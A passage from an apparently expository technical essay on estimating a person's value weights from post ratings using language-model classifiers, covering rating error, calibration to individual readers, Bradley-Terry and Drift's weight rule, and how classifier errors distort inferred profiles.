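Ana ranks the values correctly but uses higher numbers than other people, so her error is three times the classifier's. The classifier misses the post's main value but still has a low error because most of the correct answers are 0 or close to it.

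This can happen with real posts too. In *Whose Values?*, people's average rating for dominance was 0.47 on posts that the screening prompt had flagged as expressing it, and 0.37 on the others. A program that gave every post 0 for dominance would therefore be off by less than half a point on average. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' test, which used most of the same posts, GPT-4o was off by 0.60. A small error for a rare value is weak evidence that a classifier can detect that value.

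Rank correlation has the opposite bias, which is why Epstein and colleagues call it extremely conservative here. Suppose Ana gives a post 1 for caring and 0 for the other 18 values, while Ben gives it 1 for humility and 0 for the rest. Their ratings differ by only about 0.1 points on average, but the correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 for every value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the pair out. The researchers therefore recommend using the correlations to compare methods, not to judge how good any one method is.

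People do disagree, however. On caring, the average rater was 1.62 points from the others, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 6. Across all values, the average gap was 1.11 points for people and 0.76 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model did better than an individual rater on both measures, so the case for it is much stronger than the case for unmodified GPT-4o.

Neither measure directly tests whether a post that expresses more caring than another also gets a higher caring score, which a fit relies on. Yeste and Rosso show that a classifier can score respectably on a benchmark and still be biased. Their classifier gives each sentence a probability of expressing a value, and a threshold turns that into a yes or no. With the thresholds that scored best on the standard benchmark, the classifier counted 28% too many mentions of values, while another set of thresholds with the same benchmark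 score brought the total to within 1% of the correct number.

### Calibrating scores to one reader

A single score can't match two people who interpret a post differently, so Epstein and colleagues developed 25 questions to adjust the scores to an individual. For each question, the person sees a post and judges how far it reflects one value. For example, people judge "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" once for novelty and once for pleasure.

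The researchers chose the questions that best revealed disagreement between people. In a preliminary study, 51 people each rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 ratings per person. For each combination of post and value, the researchers subtracted the average rating, leaving only the differences between people. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds differences that tend to occur together. For example, people who see an unusual amount of caring in a Christmas message might also see an unusual amount of tradition in a post about veterans. The researchers call each such pattern an "eigenrater". They kept the 25 eigenraters that accounted for the most disagreement, and for each one they used the combination of post and value that stood out most as a question.

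The 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement. With 51 people, there can be at most 50 patterns, so some patterns accounted for more of the disagreement than others, but the readers didn't fall into just two or three types.

To personalize the scores, the researchers trained a separate random forest for each value, a model that averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each forest uses the fine-tuned model's scores for a post and a person's 25 answers to predict how that person would rate the post. The fine-tuned model's score for the value being predicted usually matters most. This calibration raised the average correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, with larger gains for men and for Republicans.

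The method chooses questions that divide people and doesn't try to cover every value. Seven of the 19 values, including humility and tolerance, appear in none of the questions. Calibration still changed humility the most, by an average of 0.77 points, so those changes must have come from answers about other values.

The improvement may be smaller for new users. Epstein and colleagues tested the method on held-out posts, but the people who rated those posts had also supplied ratings for training. The forests could have used a person's 25 answers partly to identify that person. The approach also requires some effort from the user, and a designer who can ask Ana 25 questions could ask about her values directly.

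### Results from newer models

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested 21 models, including some released this year, on 1,000 short Russian texts. Each model had to choose which of Schwartz's original ten values was the main one in each text, then give its second and third choices. Among the 20 models that followed the format reliably, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right answer was among the three choices 89% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemma 4, got 86% of its first choices right. An individual human annotator agreed with the reference answer 78% of the time. This comparison favours the models, because the reference answers came from two other language models, and the test included only texts on which those two agreed.

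Many of the errors went in one direction. The models labeled 30% of the universalism texts (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), but only 3% of the benevolence texts as universalism. If Ana likes posts that demand justice for strangers, such a classifier may score her as valuing care for family and friends. The models also tended to mislabel tradition as conformity and security as power. How often each error occurred varied greatly between models, and one model labeled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence. Replacing the model behind a classifier could therefore change Ana's scores even if the prompt stays the same.

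Better definitions of the values may make the labels more accurate. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) found in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* that studying a model's errors and revising the prompt several times reduced false attributions and brought the labels closer to those of experts. Such revisions can look like the definitions in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which don't count a text about trying something new as stimulation unless excitement or challenge is itself the goal.

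Koo and colleagues compared 12 models, including GPT-5.2, on 245 of their own chat conversations. Two models' ratings of the same conversation differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings over a whole chat history, the models ranked the ten values in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81. Averages are therefore much less sensitive to the choice of model than individual scores. Ana's estimated weights depend on differences between individual posts, so they don't benefit from averaging in the same way. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since Chetvergov and colleagues found the same confusions in many models.

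None of these studies repeats the comparison in *Whose Values?* with a newer model. A better model might well match the average reader more closely than GPT-4o did, but it would still need information about Ana to predict where her reading differs from the average.

### Error or a different reading

Epstein and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. In two examples from their study, participants noticed different things in the same post without misreading it. One post described an athlete thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought it was about thanking the people who inspire us, and another thought it was about the athlete's success. The other post warned of a solar storm. One participant saw concern for others in the decision to share the warning, while another thought of the beauty of the northern lights.

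The success of calibration supports this view. A person's answers about 25 posts helped predict how they rated other posts, which would not happen if disagreement came only from carelessness. The improvement also can't come simply from some people preferring high numbers, because that doesn't affect rank correlation. But the gain was modest, and even the calibrated scores leave most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Some of that variation is probably noise. Having people rate the same posts again a few weeks later would help show how much, because real differences in how people read a post, unlike slips, should persist.

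The rating procedure may also have created some disagreement. To save time, participants first judged whether a post expressed a broad group of values, and rated the narrower values only if they said yes. Two people with nearly the same view of a post could answer that first question differently, and the one who said no would then give 0 to every value in the group.

Other studies suggest that some disagreements are mistakes that people can correct. The two annotators who judged stance for *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* often disagreed at first, but agreed on all 200 texts after discussing them. Annotators' training also matters. In the data that Yeste and Rosso used, a separate team annotated each language, and the share of sentences labelled with at least one value ranged from 30% in English and French to 86% in Hebrew. A gap that large probably reflects the teams' habits,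 although the texts differed too. Milkova and Rudnev accept that a text can have several plausible readings, but argue that theory-based definitions can still rule some out.

The reading a designer should use depends on the purpose. The average reader's or a trained expert's reading is a reasonable standard for measuring how much X's algorithm promotes tradition. If the goal is to explain Ana's ratings, the standard is her own reading, even if an expert would call it wrong.

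Her reading may depend on her own values. Epstein and colleagues tested whether people who hold a value more strongly are more likely to see it in posts. They found this for 8 of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, personal security, societal security, and self-direction in thought and in action. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests. A general habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't explain the results either, because it should have affected the other 11 values too. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

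Calibrating a classifier to one person's perceptions complicates inferring that person's values. Suppose Ana is ambitious and sees achievement in posts where most readers see none. A standard classifier would miss part of what she responds to, while one calibrated to her would include it. But her ambition would then influence the scores before the designer fits weights to her ratings, so the weight on achievement would no longer capture all of her ambition.

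## How weights are estimated from ratings

Once a designer has Ana's ratings and a set of scores for each post, they can estimate her weights. The method depends on whether she gave numerical ratings, liked some of the posts, or chose between posts in pairs.

### Ratings, likes and choices

For numerical ratings, the standard method is linear regression, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. For Ana's original four posts, with w_c as the weight on caring and w_t as the weight on tradition, this comes down to two equations:

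52w_c + 16w_t = 22

16w_c + 32w_t = 0

The 52 and the 32 are the sums of the squared scores for caring and for tradition. The 22 and the 0 are the sums of those same scores, unsquared, after each is multiplied by Ana's rating of the post. The 16 measures how much the two qualities overlap, and it comes entirely from the grandmother's recipe, the only post that expresses both. The solution is 0.5 for caring and −0.25 for tradition, as before.

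Without the overlap term, Ana would seem indifferent to tradition, because her +1 for the recipe cancels her −1 for the procession. Regression accounts for the fact that the recipe also scores 4 for caring, which by itself should have given it a rating of 2. Ana rated it only 1, so tradition must have lowered its rating by a point.

For any number of posts and dimensions, the formula is

ŵ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀy,

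where X̂ is the table of scores, with one row per post, and y is the list of ratings. X̂ᵀy contains the sums of scores times ratings, and (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹ adjusts them for overlap. Designers usually add a constant as well, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't appear to value everything.

A like is a yes or a no, and a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve:

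P(like) = σ(b + w·x̂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The constant b reflects how readily Ana likes posts in general. If b is −2 and her weight on caring is 0.5, she likes 12% of posts that score 0 for caring and 73% of posts that score 6. Each extra point for caring multiplies the odds of a like by about 1.65. The fitted values of b and w are the ones that make her recorded likes and non-likes most probable.

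For choices between two items, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(Ana prefers a to b) = σ(w·(x̂_a − x̂_b)).

With weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted difference between the fire post and the procession is 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, so the model predicts Ana will choose the fire post 98% of the time. The constant b disappears because it would raise both posts equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting this model as logistic regression on differences, and adds that using it doesn't imply human values are "literally scalar or logistic".

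The model also limits which combinations of choice rates are possible. It predicts that Ana will choose the fire post over the recipe, and the recipe over the procession, 88% of the time each. Together these rates imply that she will choose the fire post over the procession 98% of the time. If the true rate for that last pair were also 88%, no weights could reproduce all three rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that real choices may not have the required structure, in which case it isn't clear what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers.

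Even when the model is right, choices determine only the ratios between weights, not their overall scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) divides the weighted difference by a "temperature", which is higher for people whose choices are more erratic. Weights of 1 and −0.5 with a temperature of 2 predict the same choices as weights of 0.5 and −0.25 with a temperature of 1. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the noise at 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. So if Ben has the same priorities as Ana but chooses half as erratically, his fitted weights will be twice as large, and he will seem to care twice as much about everything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a separate consistency parameter for each person, but notes that each person's parameter is the same in all contexts.

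Designers can standardise the weights so that people can be compared. *The Missing Coefficients* requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out the negative weight needed to express Ana's dislike of posts about tradition. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 preserves the minus signs.

### Drift's rule

Drift, Kim and colleagues' system for personalising chatbots, uses that second convention. It starts with 41 named attributes. Most describe style or expertise, such as "concise", "formal" and "internet slang", but a few are closer to values, such as "collectivist", "principled" and "eco-friendly".

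Drift scores a response for an attribute using a small language model with one or two billion parameters. It calculates the log-probability of the response after the instruction "You are an AI assistant", and again after a version with a cue, such as "You are an empathetic AI assistant". The score is the second log-probability minus the first. If the log-probability rises from −60 to −57, the cue has made the response about 20 times more probable, so the response scores 3 for empathy. The method needs no labelled examples of empathy, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture some attributes poorly.

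Drift then compares the responses that the user preferred with those they rejected. For each attribute i, it adds up the differences over all pairs:

D_i = sum of (score of preferred response − score of rejected response).

It chooses the weights p that maximise p·D, subject to p having length 1. For any p of that length, p·D equals the length of D times the cosine of the angle between p and D. This is largest when the angle is zero, so

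p = D/|D|.

Each weight is therefore proportional to the summed difference for its own attribute, regardless of the other attributes. The rule has nothing corresponding to the 16 in Ana's equations.

Kim and colleagues derive the rule from the Bradley-Terry model, but their derivation loses the adjustment for overlap. They replace the probability of each choice with the weighted difference inside σ because one always rises with the other. This is harmless for a single pair. With several pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit gains little from raising a probability that is already 98%, so the choices it explains badly have more influence on the weights. Drift's rule gives every pair the same influence, however well the weights already explain it. In effect, it calculates only the direction of the first step in a Bradley-Terry fit that starts with all the weights at zero.

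Drift's rule also depends on the scale of each classifier's scores. If a classifier doubled all its scores for caring, regression would halve the weight and the predictions would stay the same. Drift would double the summed difference and apply it to scores that had also doubled, so caring would count four times as much relative to the other attributes. An attribute can therefore dominate a profile just because its cue produces large swings in log-probability.

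To generate text, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. At each step, it adjusts the large model's scores for possible next words by the weighted effect of the seven cues on the small model. The large model needs no retraining. For one user, who said they used chatbots only to learn languages, "concise" had an average difference of 1.46, while "old-fashioned" had −1.19 and "proverb" −1.09. The pattern makes sense for a language learner, but Kim and colleagues say they had too little information about users to explain in general why particular attributes stood out.

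### How well Drift predicts choices

Kim and colleagues tested Drift on ten synthetic personas and six real people. For each persona, GPT-4 Turbo scored answers according to a written description of the character, producing about 7,600 examples on average. The researchers mainly compared Drift with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which response a person prefers, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

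A large reward model trained on all of a persona's data predicted over 85% of unseen choices. Small reward models scored below 60% with fewer than 500 examples. Drift did better with 50 examples than a small reward model did with 500, and its accuracy levelled off after about 100. It also outperformed a version that applied the same weight rule to only five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity, which were scored by a model trained for that task.

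Kim and colleagues took the real people from PRISM, a dataset of comparisons by more than a thousand chatbot users. They chose six users who had each made more than 50 comparisons, and trained on 10 to 40 comparisons per user. The reward models did little better than chance, while Drift stayed well above chance and reached about 70% for one user with 50 examples. These figures are imprecise. For instance, if a user had 60 comparisons and 40 were used for training, only 20 would be left for testing, so each test comparison would change the accuracy by five percentage points.

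Kim and colleagues tested Drift's generated text systematically only on the personas. After 100 training examples, two model judges preferred its responses to those of the unmodified model 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 55% to 56% for the best alternative. One judge was a reward model trained on the persona's data and the other was a GPT model, so the result shows that Drift can match a character as models judge it. One of the paper's two abstracts says that Drift "significantly outperforms" standard methods of learning from human feedback, while the one in the conference proceedings says only that its performance is comparable.

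A later test found a much smaller advantage. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) drew three random samples of ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons per user, and trained on 80% of the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of the remaining choices that each method predicted correctly with three open models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices pasted into the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
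| Personal reward model | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |

Drift improved accuracy by at most about two points over showing the model the user's past choices. On a second dataset, of choices between summaries, it did five points worse than that baseline with Gemma. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they gave Drift about 16 training pairs per user, far fewer than the 50 to 100 it was designed for. They tested on only about 40 pairs in each sample of PRISM users. Chance alone should move accuracy by several points in samples that small, so a two-point difference is weak evidence in either direction.

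None of these baselines shows how specific the weights are to one person. A profile can predict Ana's choices simply because most people prefer clear answers to muddled ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which learns its dimensions from data instead of naming them, tests this directly by predicting each user's choices twice, once with weights fitted to that user and once with weights fitted to a randomly chosen other user. The difference between the two results is the gain from personalisation.

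### When attributes overlap

Suppose Ana's true weights are 1 for caring and 0 for tradition. She chooses one post from each of 100 pairs. The posts in each pair differ by one point on caring and one point on tradition. The more caring post is also more traditional in 80 pairs and less traditional in the other 20. The caring and tradition differences each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Ana is slightly inconsistent and chooses the more caring post 75% of the time.

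| | Pairs | Ana chooses the more caring post | Summed difference, caring | Summed difference, tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More caring post is more traditional | 80 | 60 | +40 | +40 |
| More caring post is less traditional | 20 | 15 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | +50 | +30 |

Drift's rule turns the totals of 50 and 30 into weights of 0.86 and 0.51. Ana appears to value tradition more than half as much as caring, although tradition has no effect on her choices. More data would not correct this, because both totals would grow in the same proportion.

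Logistic regression on the same differences finds the correct weights if the scores contain no errors, but noisy scores bring back part of the problem. Ana chooses the more caring post equally often whether it is more or less traditional, so the fitted weights are 1.10 for caring and 0 for tradition. Scaling them to length 1 gives 1 and 0.

Drift's profile nevertheless predicts Ana's choices as well as the correct one does. With weights of 0.86 and 0.51, the more caring post still has the higher total in all 100 pairs, so both profiles are right 75% of the time. A test of predictive accuracy on similar pairs would not reveal the mistake. The mistake would matter if Ana had to choose between a post with one more point of caring and a post with two more points of tradition, because Drift would predict that she prefers the traditional one.

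In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one simulated agent had true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on three values, and the method learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Behaviour based on the learned weights served the three values almost exactly as well as the original behaviour did. A method can therefore match an agent's behaviour closely while giving noticeable weight to a value the agent doesn't care about.

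A correlation of 0.6 isn't unusually high for scores of this kind, since the 19 value scores in the X study by Epstein and colleagues overlapped heavily. Drift's attributes overlap too, and Yu and colleagues note that "direct" often goes with "concise". When two attributes measure nearly the same thing, as "emotional" and "empathetic" might, Drift gives each the full weight and so counts one preference twice.

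Regression can separate overlapping attributes, but its estimates are less precise because it has to rely on the cases where the attributes diverge. In Ana's case, only 20 of the 100 pairs show whether she is choosing caring or tradition. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.6 between two dimensions multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about 1.6, and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by about 10. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had this problem even with 15,000 comparisons, far more than one person could supply. The study fitted a logistic regression using 24 features scored by GPT-4. Two of the features measured whether a response agreed with the user's explicit or implicit views, and the study reports that the estimates of their separate effects may be unreliable.

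With 41 attributes and 40 pairs, a plain regression has more weights than observations, so it has no unique solution. Kim and colleagues report that logistic regression was unstable and less accurate on small samples than the rule they use in Drift. But the version they tested labelled every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, instead of using the differences within pairs. They took this approach from *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), which fits linear weights to features that a language model scores. Their comparison supports using differences within pairs, but doesn't show that ignoring the overlap between attributes is better than adjusting for it.

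A designer can also adjust partially for the correlation between values by using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The strength of the penalty is λ. When λ is 0, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the summed differences, which is Drift's rule. For a linear fit to data with the same correlation as Ana's, the ratio of caring's weight to tradition's is 0.64 + λ to 0.6λ. Tradition gets 8% of the weight that caring gets when λ is 0.1, and 37% when λ is 1. The designer can try several penalties and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the fit, although Ana's example shows that different penalties may predict almost equally well.

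### What a weight means

Weights describe how much of one value offsets another in the items that a person rated. Ana's weights of 0.5 for caring and −0.25 for tradition mean that one extra point of caring in a post offsets two extra points of tradition. If a person made only pairwise choices, the data can establish only the ratio of the weights and their signs.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an agent's value system by weights that add up to 1 and represent the "relative importance" of each value. That definition is reasonable for a simulated agent whose designer has specified everything it can care about, but Ana's weights describe only how she rates posts.

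A weight's effect on ratings also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.5 on caring and 1 on preserving nature, but the nature scores in her feed range only from 0 to 1 while the caring scores range from 0 to 6. Nature can then change a rating by at most 1 point, compared with 3 for caring. Neither the weights nor these maximum effects show which value she considers more important. Answers to a questionnaire about importance, such as the PVQ, aren't tied to the range of posts in somebody's feed.

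A person's weights may also differ between contexts. In the data that Yu and colleagues used, one person preferred numbered steps for a plain answer about cooking lasagne, but flowing text for advice on last-minute cramming. Averaging these choices would suggest that the person had no preference about format. EXACT instead finds up to three attributes that explain each past choice, and answers a new question using the attributes from the most similar earlier one. With all three models, this worked better than using one set of attributes for every question. The result shows that a single set of weights can miss a consistent pattern, but not that people's values change between topics, because the differences were mostly stylistic.

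A fitted weight can be negative, which gives it information that simpler profiles lack. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026) profiles readers on the book site Goodreads by counting the words in their reviews associated with each Schwartz value. The profiles don't use ratings, so complaints about tradition can count the same as praise for it.

### When qualities don't simply add up

All the methods so far use a weighted sum, so they assume that each dimension contributes independently of the others. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. Its setting is much like Ana's. An evaluator scores an item on several criteria and gives it an overall rating, and the researcher tries to learn how the rating depends on the scores. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the rating.

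A weighted sum provably cannot approximate some rating rules of this kind well. However much data there is, the error stays above a fixed level and is within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. This holds even if the researcher rescales each criterion nonlinearly and adds terms for combinations of criteria. A related proof shows that, without the combination terms, the model can put a fixed share of all possible pairs of items in the wrong order. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't establish that people actually use such rules.

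Kitch and Shah also prove a result that matters more for value profiles. A linear fit can reverse the importance of two criteria, even if the ratings contain no noise at all. Suppose Ana gives 1 to a post that expresses both caring and tradition, 0.1 to a post that expresses only caring, and 0 to a post that expresses only tradition. Caring on its own is worth more to her than tradition on its own. She rates nine posts:

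| Post expresses | Number of posts | Ana's rating | Prediction of the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and tradition | 4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Only caring | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Only tradition | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The weights with the smallest squared error are 0.25 for caring and 0.6 for tradition. They give a large error on the one post that expresses only tradition, because this keeps the errors on the other eight small. If the feed had contained four posts with only tradition and one with only caring, caring would have had the larger weight. So the order of Ana's values in the profile depends on which posts the algorithm showed her.

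Their alternative, regularised isotonic regression, uses the data to determine how far to depart from a weighted sum. It fits a function that never falls as a criterion rises, minimising the squared error of the predictions plus λ times the squared distance between the function and the nearest linear one. At λ = 0 the function can take any shape that never falls, and an infinite λ forces it to be linear. The researcher fits the function with a range of λ values on three-quarters of the data, keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refits on all the data.

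Kitch and Shah show that their method loses little accuracy when preferences are linear. When preferences aren't linear, its error still shrinks towards zero as the data grow. In simulations with two criteria where the weaker one determined the rating, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of their method with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000.

On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their method predicted overall ratings with about 12% less error than linear weights, and it eliminated 69% of the error that a better function could remove. Linear weights were therefore fairly good at predicting ratings but much worse at describing how travellers reached them. Going from one star to two for service made a large difference to the overall rating, while going from four to five made almost none. Peer reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, showed the opposite pattern.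 An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall score when the other criteria had low scores, and about 1.2 when they had high scores.

Both datasets pool thousands of people, so they don't show how any one person combines criteria. Kitch and Shah cite more direct evidence from interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

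The method would be hard to apply to Ana's values. The designer must know in advance that more of a quality never lowers her rating. That assumption is safe for the cleanliness of a hotel room, but not for tradition, which some people like and others dislike. The method also needs far more ratings as the number of criteria grows. Kitch and Shah's bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of ratings and d the number of criteria. By that formula, halving the bound takes 4 times as many ratings with two criteria, and more than 500,000 times as many with 19 values.

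A smaller change is to add a few products of scores to an ordinary regression. Adding the product of caring and tradition would reproduce all nine of Ana's ratings exactly, with weights of 0.1 on caring, 0 on tradition and 0.9 on the product. But 19 values have 171 such products, and few people rate enough posts to estimate a weight for each, so the designer would have to guess which combinations matter to Ana.

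## How classifier errors change the inferred profile

A fit treats the classifier's scores as if they were correct. When the scores contain errors, the weights change too, in ways that a designer can calculate. Suppose the scores for a post are

x̂ = Ax + b + e.

As before, x is the list of the post's true qualities, which here means the qualities as Ana reads them, and x̂ is the list of scores. The matrix A records how much each quality contributes to each score, including any effect of a post's tolerance on its caring score. The list b contains constant offsets, such as an extra point for caring on every post. The list e is random error, which differs from post to post and is unrelated to the post's qualities or Ana's rating.

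Subtracting the average from every score and rating, known as centring, removes b. A linear regression then depends on how the scores vary with one another and how they vary with the ratings. Let S be the covariance matrix of the true qualities, which records how much each one varies and how far they rise and fall together, and let E be the same matrix for the errors. Because the errors are unrelated to the qualities, the covariance of the scores is ASAᵀ + E. Because Ana's rating is w·x plus unrelated noise, the covariance of the scores with her ratings is ASw. As the number of ratings grows, regression tends towards the inverse of the first multiplied by the second:

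ŵ → (ASAᵀ + E)⁻¹ASw.

ASw measures how closely each score goes with Ana's ratings. As in the regression on her four posts, the inverse removes the credit that a quality gets only because it overlaps with another. If the scores are perfect, the formula reduces to S⁻¹Sw = w, but errors make the inverse remove the wrong amount of credit. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem for regressions that use a model's output as data, and the formula is a special case of it.

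### Random error

Suppose Ana's ratings depend only on caring, so her true weights are 1 for caring and 0 for tradition. Both qualities have a variance of 1 across the posts she rates, and their correlation is 0.6. The classifier scores tradition perfectly, but its caring scores contain random error with a variance of 1. The weights then solve

2w_c + 0.6w_t = 1

0.6w_c + w_t = 0.6.

The 2 in the first equation is the variance of the caring scores, half of it real and half error. The solution is about 0.39 for caring and 0.37 for tradition, so tradition looks almost as important to Ana as caring, even though she doesn't respond to it at all. With perfect scores, the 2 would be a 1, and the solution would be 1 for caring and 0 for tradition.

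Tradition gets this weight because its score helps predict Ana's ratings. A post's caring score is unreliable, and a high tradition score makes it more likely that the post expresses caring. The caring score alone would account for 50% of the variation that caring causes in Ana's ratings, and adding the tradition score raises this to 61%. The false profile is therefore the best linear predictor these scores allow, and a designer who only wants to rank similar posts should use it, even though it misdescribes Ana's values.

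An error this large is plausible. With it, the caring score correlates at 0.71 with the true quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as graders of student essays, and their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because the human graders also made errors.

More ratings make the wrong answer more precise. If the noise in Ana's ratings also has a variance of 1, a typical 95% confidence interval for her weight on tradition would be:

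| Number of ratings | Interval for tradition (true weight 0) |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.20 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 to 0.39 |

The interval is wide enough to include the true value with 20 ratings, but excludes it by 100. Battaglia and colleagues show more generally that when scoring and sampling errors are similar in size, the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) simulated regressions on a noisy measure of text, with a true coefficient of −2. When the measure had little noise, the typical error in the coefficient fell only from 0.18 with 5,000 documents to 0.17 with 50,000.

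A classifier that gives yes-or-no labels can have high accuracy and still make large errors. Suppose 10% of posts express tolerance, and a classifier catches half of them and wrongly labels 5% of the rest. It is right about 90.5% of all posts, but only 53% of the posts it labels express tolerance, compared with 5.5% of those it doesn't label. If tolerance adds one point to Ana's ratings, it raises her ratings of the labelled posts by 0.53 points on average and her ratings of the others by 0.055, so her inferred weight for tolerance is 0.47 instead of 1.

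Published studies have found shifts of this size. Canen and Enamorado re-analysed more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. The original study had found that speeches using language associated with women's topics drew fewer reactions. After Canen and Enamorado corrected for errors in the language measure, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%. Battaglia and colleagues re-analysed job advertisements that a highly accurate classifier had labelled as remote or not. Most of the uncorrected estimates of how remote work relates to wages fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

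### Constant offsets

If a classifier adds one point to every post's caring score, comparisons between two posts don't change, because the extra points cancel. In a regression with a constant, the offset changes only the constant. For Ana's original four posts, the weights stay at 0.5 and −0.25, and the constant becomes −0.5. Without a constant, the weights would become 0.43 and −0.32.

Offsets matter when they change partway through the data. The models in Sunkavalli's audit correlated about equally well with human graders, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing a model with a newer version from the same company moved scores by up to 133 points, and one provider withdrew a model during the study. If a designer switches models halfway through Ana's history and the new one scores caring one point higher, the switch adds 0.25 to the variance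 of the scoring error. It distorts the profile more if Ana's feed or mood changed at the same time, because the fit will then attribute the effect of that change to caring.

The designer can avoid this by re-scoring all the posts with one model, or by fitting a separate constant for each version. Sunkavalli also recommends regularly re-scoring a fixed set of texts to detect version changes. In the study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes.

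### Mixing between values

Mixing happens when one value raises the score for another. For example, the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested confused concern for all people with care for those close to oneself. In half of their errors, the models chose a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected by chance. The errors didn't cancel out across the whole test, and the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

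Mixing can make a person who is indifferent to a value appear to oppose it. Suppose a classifier moves 30% of the universal concern in each post into the caring score, with no random error. Ben's ratings depend only on caring, with a weight of 1. His fitted weights are 1 for caring and −0.43 for universal concern. A post that demands justice for strangers gets some points for caring, but Ben rates it neutral, so the fit gives universal concern a negative weight to cancel those points.

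If the mixing is severe, a profile can credit a person with the wrong value. Suppose a classifier moves 80% of universal concern into the caring score, and Ana now responds only to universal concern. Suppose also that the two qualities are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that both scores contain random error with a variance of 0.25. Regression gives Ana weights of 0.48 for universal concern and 0.38 for caring. A rule like Drift's, which ignores overlap between scores, would give caring four times the weight of universal concern.

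Scores can also share errors. A grader who likes an essay overall may give it high marks for everything, including qualities it lacks. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Sunkavalli also found it in language models, but found no convincing evidence that it was stronger there than in trained human graders. Suppose the caring and tradition scores for each post contain the same error, with a variance of 0.5, and Ana again responds only to caring. Her inferred weights would be 0.81 for caring and −0.19 for tradition, because subtracting some of the tradition score removes part of the shared error. Asking the model about each quality separately halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask for all 19 values at once, which is cheaper but may produce more shared errors.

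### Errors that depend on who is writing

The formula assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on all posts. If the errors depend on the author, dialect or topic, two people with the same values can get different profiles because they read different things.

Researchers first studied this problem in classifiers for offensive language. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The models learned part of this bias from human annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told its probable dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work and attributes the problem to systems that judge posts by vocabulary instead of by what the posts do.

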